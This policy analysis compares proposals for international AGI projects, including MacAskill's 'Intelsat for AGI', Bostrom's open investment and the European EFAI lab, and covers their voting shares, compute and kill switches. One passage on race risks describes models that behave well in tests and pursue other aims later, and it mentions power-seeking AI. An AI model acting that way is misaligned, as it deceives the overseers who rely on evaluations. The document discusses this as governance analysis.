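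Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the philosopher William MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", and a draft treaty. MacAskill modelled his plan on Intelsat because Intelsat let the United States lead while requiring wider support for the biggest decisions.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Ban on outside development? | Who may use the result | Military use |
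|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Any state that signs | No voting rules yet | Yes, above a compute limit | All signatories share the benefits | No specific rule |
| "CERN for AI" (2024) | The US and close partners first, with companies; ideally every country later | Wide public and government input; voting rules still open | Not at first | Everyone, often through weaker versions | Outside the project, with a possible exception for defence |
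| US-led allied partnership (2024) | The US, democratic allies and companies | The US, after consulting the others | No, but the partnership gets the best chips first | Users in member countries, with the US getting the most access | No ban |
| "Intelsat for AGI" (2026) | Nine founders; other states and companies can buy in | The US on most matters; two-thirds of votes on major ones | Yes, above 10²⁷ operations, unless the project approves | Members, and states in good standing with restricted access | No specific rule |

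None of the four plans has a clear rule on military use, which is a serious gap for a dual-use technology. Brundage calls military use one of the hardest parts and considers two options. States might keep the project civilian and negotiate separate limits on less advanced military AI, such as autonomous weapons. Or they might allow defensive military work inside the project and share the results widely, so that no country could easily attack another. The second option requires states to distinguish defensive work from offensive work, which is difficult with a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

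### Who could stop a military deployment?

MacAskill calls his plan, a draft from Forethought, a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. But it is specific enough for readers to work out who could stop the project from giving its AI to an army.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, the most important chip producer, to make it easier for China to join. China could join only as an ordinary member, because he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

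The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in "good standing", meaning those that had not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of that 10% would be split equally among these countries and half by population. The project would sell the last 23% in stages to other states and to companies, but only states could vote. Countries that lost their good standing would also lose all AI-related trade with the members.

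Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. If current trends continue, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The United States would then have to pay at least $520 billion, and the other eight founders together at least $150 billion. If those eight paid equally, New Zealand would owe nearly $19 billion, roughly 7% of its annual GDP.

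Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its aims, when to deploy a model, and whether to publish the weights. In his main text, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, but the draft treaty leaves out this condition.

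Suppose the United States wants to give a new model to its armed forces, and this counts as a deployment. Under the main text, any four founders, such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, can block it, however small their shares. Under the draft treaty, the result depends on who has bought the shares and who can vote. It is unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, since the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

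| Who buys the 23% for sale | Does the 10% for countries in good standing vote? | US share of votes | Extra support the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Yes | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| States | No | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | None |

In the first case, the United States could only just reach two-thirds of the votes with the support of all eight other founders. The states outside the founding group would together hold 33%, slightly too little to block a decision without a founder's help. If companies bought the shares instead, the United States could deploy the model over everyone else's objections, because companies would have no votes and their purchases would leave other governments with fewer.

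The United States might also avoid the two-thirds rule. Once the project had released a model to civilian customers, it could argue that supplying the model to an army was an ordinary decision, which it could settle with its own 52% of the vote. Other members could object that the treaty promises not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. But enforcing the treaty is itself a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.

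MacAskill would back up the votes with physical safeguards. Half the project's compute would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking the weights would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

The text does not specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. If so, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, including services that hospitals relied on, to prevent one military use. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a more precise arrangement. Several countries would each hold a secret key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys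 and the centres needed four messages, six countries would have to stop sending them to cause a shutdown.

Splitting the weights would protect a stored model better than one in daily use, because the machines that answer users need the complete weights in a usable form. A government that seized those machines might get the model too. Spreading the machines out can also slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites.

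### What a race could lead to

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the United States could lose an AI race with China, the race could start a war, or the winner could lose control of the AI it built.

A race could lead to war. Rivals can't measure each other's AI ability the way they can count missiles, so each government might overestimate its own strength and expect to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might attack first, and one that feared a very fast attack might let software decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction.

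Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build advanced AI could end with developers losing control of what they build. A developer trains a model by rewarding what it does, without knowing for certain why the model does it, so the model may behave well in tests and pursue other aims later. Safety work takes time and skilled people, and a race leaves less of both for it and makes rival countries less willing to compare their methods. If several developers are close to superintelligence, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These are informed guesses, but the danger need not be very likely to justify some caution.

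### Time, talent and secrets

Companies that joined a single project would have less reason to race one another, and the project might get far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. Brundage adds that an outsider could not overcome a large lead just by skipping safety work. MacAskill thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. To get such a lead, though, he would have the project pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. AGI would then arrive sooner, which he would gladly accept in return for more control over its development.

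The lead helps only if the project uses it to be careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that if governments merge their companies in order to beat China, they may find it politically harder to pause when it matters most. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and some publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. Governments can regulate several companies without merging them. If they regulate them well, a merger might add much less time for caution than it would in an uncontrolled race.

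Brundage also argues that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one developer today, and it may not be the one with the most capable model. In a joint project, both could work on the system that most needs them, and experts from each company could try to break the others' models. However, putting everyone in one organisation may narrow the range of ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that their consortium could run up to ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership.

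Security rules could deter some of the people the project tries to recruit. Belfield says protection against foreign intelligence services might involve windowless rooms, no personal devices, limits on travel, and questions about finances and sex lives. He expects such rules to make hiring and research much harder. Hausenloy and colleagues would also forbid staff to work on similar AI after they left.

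Every additional member also gives spies another way in. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, passed secrets to the Soviet Union from inside the American atomic bomb project, and Khan later took secrets from Urenco. Brundage suggests dividing the project's methods among teams so that no one person could reveal them all. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban and share the benefits, but admit few people to the most advanced research. Either arrangement would help contain a leak, but it would also give most members something closer to shared access than to joint development, because they would pay for models that their own engineers could not rebuild.

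It is unclear whether one project would be safer from theft than several companies. A single project has fewer systems to defend and could get more help from intelligence agencies, but Forethought expects rivals to try to break into it sooner and with more effort. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing a model, let alone a foreign state. He ranks an allied project above private companies on security but below a purely national one. That seems right, because governments can impose stricter rules than companies can, but each extra government adds people to vet.

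### Who controls the monopoly?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI began to improve very quickly, the first project to build AGI might be able to decide what happened next for the whole world, including whether anyone else got the technology. The note describes this as speculative. But if there is a real chance of it, other countries have a strong reason to want a say before the project succeeds.

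MacAskill expects a group of democracies to be less likely to produce a dictatorship than one democracy acting alone, because each member would fear domination by the others and demand protection. Belfield similarly argues that a president could secretly order a surprise attack with a national AI, but would find this difficult with an AI that allies and companies helped to run. Rivals might therefore be less afraid of a joint project.

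Yet one shared project might be more dangerous than several separate ones because it would have no competitors, which is the main objection in Forethought's 2024 note. Today an OpenAI researcher has the skill and a commercial reason to expose misconduct at Google or Anthropic. If everyone worked for the same project, few outsiders could tell whether its leaders had secretly trained the AI to obey them personally. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, and could keep them for itself and its government. The note concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good.

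Designers could reduce this danger by allowing many companies to adapt the project's models and compete for customers. They could also forbid the project from funding political campaigns or buying media companies. But a monopoly would have no competitor to lose customers to if it broke these rules, so someone would have to enforce them. Forethought had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

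The 2024 objection applies to any single Western project, including a purely American one. The objection would be weaker if foreign governments had real vetoes. MacAskill's main text gives them vetoes over major decisions, but his draft treaty could leave them with none. In Belfield's partnership, they can complain or leave. If they left, the project would lose their money and perhaps chips, but the United States would keep the model, much as it kept the F-35 after removing Turkey.

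More vetoes would also make the project slower. Brundage accepts that it could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy and wants its founders to plan how to close it if that happens. He also warns that a member with a secret AI programme could vote for delay, supposedly out of caution, while its own scientists caught up. He suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no such interest in delay.

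Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains how MacAskill would keep his project fast by giving other countries a real say on only a few major questions and having the United States run it day to day. This may be the only arrangement Washington would accept. It works well if dangerous choices are distinct decisions, such as whether to release a model, but badly if they build up through many small ones, such as how much compute safety research gets each week.

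### A coalition without China

Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". Rivals could share CERN and the International Space Station because neither had much direct military value, but frontier AI has such value, and each country would expect the other to steal what it could. Brundage is more hopeful. He thinks the project would soon have to address the question of China, and that both countries might take part if the first step, on security, was effective and open. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the two countries leading the effort together but do not discuss whether this is politically possible.

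A project without China could make the race worse. Forethought suggests that China might respond by merging its laboratories, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. If China merged its laboratories more efficiently than the West did, the Western lead could shrink.

Rendall and colleagues add that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence at present. They see less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race, and cite research that traces the story of a race mostly to American sources, including technology companies with an interest in telling it. The United States has also loosened some restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This evidence comes from public behaviour, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. Chinese companies are competing hard and are only months behind, but competing for customers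 is different from a national effort to build superintelligence first. A Western project that set out to win could provoke such an effort.

Some Americans would answer that the West should get ahead first and negotiate afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety and then let it set the terms of an international agreement. Rendall and colleagues reply that he does not explain how the United States would make China accept those terms without a war, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. Sharing control with allies partly answers the worry about a dictator, but China has no more reason to accept terms from nine countries than from the United States alone.

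Belfield responds that the partners could use the project to reassure China. They would need to tell one another when a large training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. They could pass some of this to Beijing, along with edited risk assessments, without revealing how to build the model. This would be useful, but it is a form of knowledge sharing, which the American government or companies could do without a joint project.

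MacAskill relies more on incentives. If China were in good standing, it would get a share of the profits, restricted access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty. In exchange, it would have to ask a body in which the United States held most of the votes for permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations. The Soviet Union turned down a similar bargain in 1946, when it was much further behind in atomic weapons than China is in AI.

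Rendall and colleagues think an international monopoly on advanced AI would face some of the same obstacles as the plans to control atomic energy. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which might succeed even if everything else failed. They would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing international discussions. Each country would have a reason to share what it learned, since none benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

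### Restricting only the dangerous abilities

Most plans for a shared project would stop outsiders from training any very large model, including one that might help to cure diseases. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that this restriction is too broad. He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that were both very large and meant to produce certain dangerous abilities. The most important is the ability to do AI research, because he expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can fully automate that research. Others include designing chips and engineering diseases. Companies could still build large models for other purposes.

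He also proposes that governments fund AI abilities that help people cope with rapid change, through grants, prizes or promises to buy a system once it met a set standard. His examples include AI that forecasts events, analyses policies, teaches people quickly, or finds agreements that would benefit both sides of a dispute. Companies would lose less under this plan than under a general ban, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race, because they could still use many advanced systems.

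Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so MacAskill thinks inspectors could watch them closely. The project could test a model's abilities at intervals during training and place its own supervisors inside the company. The law would not need a perfect definition of AI research, just as fraud is illegal even though no law lists every way to commit it.

Forethought acknowledges two risks: the list might miss a dangerous ability, and a customer might train a permitted model further to give it a forbidden one. Events since then have made both more serious. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general gains in coding and reasoning, and AI research depends heavily on the same abilities. Leading developers already use AI in their research, so governments would now have to take away a tool those companies rely on.

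The helpful abilities are also dual-use. An AI that forecasts events for a finance ministry could forecast an enemy's movements for a general, and one that helps diplomats find a compromise might also reveal how much the other side would concede. MacAskill notes that a country can benefit when its rival has some of these abilities, such as skill in finding agreements. That makes those abilities good candidates for sharing between rivals, even though they are dual-use.

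### Buying shares in place of a joint project

Bostrom argues that states may not need a joint project to share control and profits. Under what he calls open global investment, one or more private companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing an unsafe model. It would also promise not to nationalise them or force foreign owners to sell.

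The main attraction is that most of what this approach needs already exists. Investors understand company law, the money doesn't have to come from taxpayers, and nobody has to wait for a treaty. Powerful people in many countries would lose money if a government seized the company, so they would have a reason to defend the company. Rivals would still have reasons to build their own AI, but Bostrom thinks a share in the profits might reduce their urgency a little.

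Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American state project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. About 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States. If they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is slightly more equal but still extremely unequal. He is also comparing it only with a purely American project, whereas MacAskill's plan would give every country in good standing a stake, including those whose citizens could never afford shares.

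Shares give their owners even less protection against the host government than MacAskill's votes would. Bostrom recognises that the United States might restrict sales of the best AI to foreigners for military reasons. If a foreign government had owned 20% of Anthropic when the US government suspended access to the company's models in June 2026, it might have kept its claim on the profits, but its hospitals would still have lost the models. Bostrom suggests placing data centres abroad and giving foreign governments kill switches, much the same safeguards as in "Intelsat for AGI".

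Bostrom's strongest argument is about monopoly. A joint project would not by itself stop anyone else from building AGI, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from starting Intersputnik. States would also have to agree to close or limit their own projects. Bostrom asks why states that could agree to this could not do the same in favour of a single company with shareholders from every country. Much of the extra safety would come from restricting other projects and the lead this created, whoever owned the developer.

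Joint ownership might still make such a ban easier to accept. Bostrom concedes that China could be more willing to give up its own projects for an organisation run by governments than for an American company, even if China could buy as many of the company's shares as anyone else. Other countries might also see a joint project as more legitimate, and they would have a financial reason to prefer it, because the United States would normally collect most of the tax on an American company's profits.

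## How far have groups of states got in building AI together?

By December 2026 no group of states had trained a frontier model together. Seven European governments had just launched a laboratory that might try, but it had not yet opened. American, Australian and British forces had gone further in one way by exchanging trained AI models since 2023, but these were narrow models for jobs such as finding targets.

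### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, the EU's executive, at a technology summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, EFAI will be an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for a university. The founders want it to look beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and hope it will keep leading researchers in Europe and produce new companies.

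EFAI is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that three or more EU countries can ask the Commission to create. An EDIC can own equipment, hire staff and sign contracts in its own name. Companies and countries outside the EU may join one, but EU governments must together keep most of the votes. Eight countries have formed an EDIC to share digital services for schools (European Commission, *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*). At the launch, EFAI's consortium still needed approval, which the Commission promised to speed up.

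The initial funding exceeds €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of it over five years. They include AMD, an American chip company, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computers. A GPU hour is one hour's work by one AI processor. According to Paperjam's *IA*, a news report from Luxembourg, the governments still have to settle how much each will contribute. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

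EFAI appears to have grown out of a plan that France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025 under the name European Frontier AI Initiative. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that it would launch in late March. By February its planners had chosen early research topics but not a site, a leader or a source of money (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). If EFAI is the same project, it gained five more governments but lost eight months. That is a long time in this field, where the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones in December.

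### How much computing power that is

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU hours a year equals about 11,400 processors running continuously. For comparison, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a research organisation in Brussels, estimated that a competitive European project would need 200,000 "superchips" with two AI processors each, or 400,000 processors.

| | AI processors | EFAI's planned hours as a share |
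|---|---|---|
| EFAI's hours, spread over a year | 11,400 | 100% |
| Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany | 24,000 | 48% |
| One of the EU's planned "gigafactories" | 100,000 or more | 11% or less |
| CFG's estimate for a competitive project | 400,000 | 3% |

The governments could therefore keep their promise with less than half of one existing computer. The leading companies use far more computing power. In October 2025 Anthropic, which also has other suppliers, announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, and it expected the deal to bring more than a gigawatt of capacity into use in 2026. Even if each of EFAI's 11,400 processors needed two kilowatts, including cooling, together they would draw about 23 megawatts, less than a fortieth of the capacity Anthropic expected from that deal.

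These comparisons are rough, because a new processor can do several times the work of an old one. If EFAI's processors are like Nvidia's H100, each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40% of that during training. A year's 100 million processor-hours would then provide 100 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If EFAI spent its whole first year on a single training run, that run would use about seven times as many operations as it took to train GPT-4, but less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released two years earlier, in 2025.

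EFAI may not need to match it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million GPU hours. EFAI could pay for about 35 runs of that size every year, although DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments. The laboratory would therefore have enough computing power to test new methods on fairly large models, which is close to its stated aim, but not enough to keep a European model level with the best American ones using the methods American companies use now.

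At $2 an hour, a plausible price for renting an older processor, the public hours would cost $200 million a year, compared with the €160 million a year that comes from the private partners.

### Open science and military use

The founders' press release justifies public support for AI by its importance to industry, science and "democratic resilience". Defence is not on that list. But the research topics that Bertuzzi reported in February all have military uses:

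- reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results;
- agentic AI, which carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions;
- physical AI, which controls robots and other machines;
- world models, which predict how surroundings will change.

A world model that helps a warehouse robot avoid shelves could also help a drone fly through a building.

If EFAI publishes such work, any army can use it, including Russia's. EFAI's founders cannot avoid this problem because they have chosen a general-purpose technology, whereas CERN's founders could largely avoid it through their choice of subject.

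CFG had wanted a less open laboratory. Its *Frontier AI initiative*, written about the earlier Franco-German plan, recommends that the laboratory take on the "security-sensitive and dual-use work" that needs careful oversight and is best done in-house. A laboratory doing that work could not publish everything. CFG also expected spies to target the laboratory, and gave reliable defence systems as one reason for building more trustworthy AI.

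One workable compromise is for EFAI to publish its scientific findings but keep the weights of its most capable models private. Another is to have reviewers check sensitive papers before publication. Someone would still have to decide what counted as sensitive, and the partners may disagree. A government might want to hold back a method for finding software flaws, while researchers who came to EFAI for its openness would want to publish it. The companies that supply most of the money may want early access to discoveries, which would also limit openness. The founders could settle these questions in the consortium's statutes, before the laboratory makes any discoveries that its members disagree about.

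### The larger partnership on paper

EFAI includes only three of the world's largest economies, and all its members belong to the EU. The November 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is more ambitious. Its 29 contributors, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, address "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and computers but cannot stay at the frontier alone. They leave the choice of members open. Their chart of computing power groups Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and some contributors came from South Korea and India.

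The chart shows those six countries with the combined equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These totals are much too low, because the underlying data cover only some of the world's large clusters. Epoch AI's later estimate for chips smuggled into China is nearly three times the chart's total for the country. The ratios may be more reliable, and by that measure the United States has almost 14 times as much computing power as the six combined.

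The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards. If ten countries each trained an equivalent model, they would pay for the same thing ten times. The same reasoning applies to data that experts have to clean and label by hand. Running a model costs more as more people use it, so each country can pay for its own use.

Abecassis and colleagues do not expect the partnership to match American spending. They argue that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral used better designs to get fairly close to the frontier for less money. The partnership could also specialise in reliability, which hospitals, banks and ministries need before they depend on a model. It would have a few main sites rather than one per member, and its managers could act without asking every government.

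They also describe a French and British project on federated learning, a way to train a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Each computing centre trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes. The partners combine the changes, distribute the improved model and repeat the process. This would help governments that will not let medical records leave the country. However, an expert can sometimes work out part of the data from the changes, and constant communication between distant centres slows the training of large models.

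Unlike EFAI's founders, Abecassis and colleagues openly say they want their partnership to strengthen its members' armed forces. They warn against planning a country's defence around a foreign model whose owner can withdraw it. They do not propose rules for military use, although some bridge powers export weapons widely and others have strict limits. They also argue that it would be harder for a partnership than for a single country to withhold technology, because its members would have different interests. This would help countries that want access, but it could make it harder to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

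### Costs and a late start

The blueprint has no dated timetable, but it projects how much the largest projects will cost:

| Year | Largest training run | Largest computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These are prices for one run or one cluster, not annual budgets, and a leading company may pay for several in a year. Abecassis and colleagues estimated them by extending past trends, in which the cost of a run rose by a factor of 2.4 a year and the cost of a cluster by a factor of 1.9, but they warn that the figures are unreliable. CFG uses a growth factor of 3.5 a year for the cost of developing a frontier model. At that rate, from the same starting point, a run in 2028 would cost nearly $21 billion instead of $6.6 billion.

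On either projection, EFAI's first billion euros would not pay for a single leading training run in 2028, though it would have been enough in 2025, when the blueprint appeared. Delay is therefore expensive for a partnership that plans to follow the leaders' methods. It matters less for one that hopes to find a cheaper method, but nobody can promise to find one by a certain date.

Europe's public computers are also arriving later than assumed in the blueprint, which relied on having five gigafactories (very large AI data centres with at least 100,000 chips each) by 2027. The EU opened its call for seven of them only on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Few are likely to be running by the end of 2027.

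Supporters of European AI have repeatedly set deadlines. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* on a group that gave Europe one year to act and wanted it to hold 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030. The group includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The EU held about 5% of the world's AI compute in late 2025. To triple that share in four years, its annual growth factor would have to be about 1.3 times the world's. If the world's capacity doubled in a year, for example, the EU's would have to become 2.6 times as large.

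On 30 November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If EFAI opens on schedule, between 5 and 14 of those months will remain. People who want money have a reason to make deadlines sound short, and the deadlines in earlier warnings of this kind have passed without settling whether Europe can catch up. The EU's budget cycle provides a firmer date. The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists, points out that governments are now negotiating the budget for 2028 to 2034. If they leave large AI projects out of it, the next one does not begin until 2035.

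### American chips and scarce researchers

A European laboratory would still run on American processors. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the partnership work on models first rather than try to replace every foreign part at once. The new LUMI-AI supercomputer shows how much of the hardware Europe can supply. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that Bull, a company owned by the French state, will build it in Finland. Six countries and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, are paying for it. The cooling and the connections between processors will be European, but the processors will come from AMD, an American company.

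This dependence is less dangerous than relying on an American model accessed over a network. The US government could stop new deliveries, but the chips already in Finland would keep working, much as a Urenco centrifuge does after delivery. An embargo would do its damage slowly, as the machine aged and rivals bought newer ones. AMD's investment in EFAI may give the company a commercial reason to oppose an embargo, but it would have to comply with one.

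Researchers are harder to secure than chips. Abecassis and colleagues observe that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite plentiful computing power, partly because it had too few leading researchers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Two such packages would use up roughly a year of EFAI's announced cash. EFAI will have to attract people in other ways, such as by offering them freedom to publish and to work on subjects that companies neglect. If governments later impose secrecy for security reasons, it will lose some of that appeal.

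It is encouraging that 30 leading researchers backed the earlier plan, but signing a letter of support takes much less commitment than leaving a job in California to join such a project.

### Many projects at once

European governments are also dividing their effort. Kostanic (2026), in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, interviews Piotr Sankowski, a Polish computer scientist who signed the October letter and blames national silos for holding the continent back. The joint projects overlap as well:

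- The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announces a competition to fund one project that will train a frontier model.
- The European Commission's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* describes a separate research grant for training a frontier model that is safe and uses less computing power.
- Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is spending €125 million on up to ten teams that want to found frontier laboratories. According to *SPRIND Next Frontier AI* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, up to three winners should then be ready to raise €1 billion each.
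- RAISE, an EU network for AI in science, has €107 million, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. Research centres from 17 countries won the contest to run a pilot institute within it, as reported in Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026).

The largest sum is for industrial AI. Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, reports that 19 EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into it. They are using an EU procedure that lets governments subsidise companies more generously if the projects serve a common European interest. Each government normally pays companies in its own country. The countries coordinate their plans but do not jointly own a laboratory or a model.

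Some of this duplication is useful. Nobody knows which research will succeed, and small competing teams can try more ideas than one large organisation would allow. Abecassis and colleagues themselves recommend many small exploratory projects alongside a few large ones. Duplication becomes wasteful when several projects each want to train a very large model, because that cost is fixed and sharing it saves the most. A sensible division of work would have the small programmes compete and then give the best methods to one well-equipped project. In December 2026 no single body had the authority to arrange this.

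The name "CERN for AI" adds to the confusion because it has been used for different projects, as the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a research organisation in Geneva, found when it surveyed the proposals. In 2017 the American scientist Gary Marcus wanted an international effort to teach machines to read. In February 2025 the European Commission applied the comparison to its plan for gigafactories, which are computing centres rather than a research laboratory. CFG used it for a European laboratory that would build frontier models and also help governments respond to threats such as cyberwarfare, although CERN's convention rules out work for military requirements. Others have meant a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced AI. A minister who endorses a "CERN for AI" has therefore not taken a position on who would join, what they would build or whether armies could use it.

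### Sharing AI among military allies

Allied armed forces have practical reasons to share AI. When they fight together, an American drone may be the first to detect a tank that threatens Australian soldiers. A model trained on pictures from English fields may also fail to recognise the same tank in a desert, so each country benefits from the others' data.

Australia, Britain and the United States have done the most visible joint work on AI. They announced the AUKUS pact in 2021, mainly to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part covers AI and other advanced technologies. In April 2023 they held their first joint AI trial at Upavon in southern England. A mixed group of drones and ground vehicles searched for military targets, including tanks, and tracked them. The three countries exchanged trained models during the trial and retrained some of them while the drones were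 in the air.

Later that year, in South Australia, they tested whether robotic vehicles could complete their missions under electronic attack. In 2024, during a large American exercise, they operated their drones together to shorten the time between spotting a target and responding to it. The defence ministers had also announced in December 2023 that common algorithms would run on the P-8A patrol aircraft and process signals from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. All three countries already fly the P-8A, so engineers did not have to adapt the software to three different aircraft.

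The AUKUS partners have shared data, algorithms, finished models and some operations. This goes beyond the F-35 programme, in which the United States refused to give its partners the source code. But sharing a model for recognising tanks is a smaller concession than sharing the F-35's source code, because the model does one job and its owner can replace it. Each country has kept command of its own forces. American export rules required licences for much of the cooperation until 2024, when the United States exempted most transfers to Australia and Britain. Some listed technologies are excluded from the exemption and still need permission.

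The governments organised the trials as demonstrations and reported the results themselves. The trials showed that the models could run on partners' equipment, but not how often the models mistook a farm vehicle for a tank or how they would perform in a long war.

NATO, with 32 members, has relied more on buying AI than on building it. In March 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational headquarters. Officers use it to combine intelligence from many sources, plan operations and identify possible targets. The purchase took six months from the first statement of requirements, far less than a joint design would have needed. It provided shared access to the system, but Palantir kept the know-how behind it.

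Relying on a single supplier from the strongest member leaves the other members exposed if relations worsen. NATO partly addressed this problem in another contract in November 2025, when it chose Google to provide a training and analysis centre in Poland with a computing system that can run without any connection to the internet or to Google. Google cannot switch off such a system remotely, but NATO still depends on the company for updates and repairs.

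NATO countries develop some technology together, mostly by supporting companies. Twenty-four of them, not including the United States, put €1 billion into the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups working on AI, robotics and other fields. The EU's European Defence Fund pays for military research, including work on AI, and generally requires participants from at least three countries. Europe thus has separate institutions and budgets for civilian and defence AI, but researchers in the defence projects can read whatever EFAI publishes.

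In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train AI models on Ukrainian combat data. The data are valuable because they show real equipment under camouflage, smoke and jamming, and Ukraine's partners can't produce them at home. In return, Ukraine can gain better models for its own defence, and its partners do not have to agree on a joint laboratory or a common weapon first.

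### Who joins with whom

| Project | Participants | What they share | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Seven EU countries, the Commission and companies | Money, computing time and research | National AI companies and military programmes |
| LUMI-AI | EuroHPC and six countries | A supercomputer | The design of its American processors |
| EU industrial AI programme | 19 EU countries | A common plan and permission to give subsidies | Each government's spending on its own companies |
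| AUKUS trials | Australia, Britain and the United States | Data, algorithms, trained models and some operations | Command of forces and technologies on the American list |
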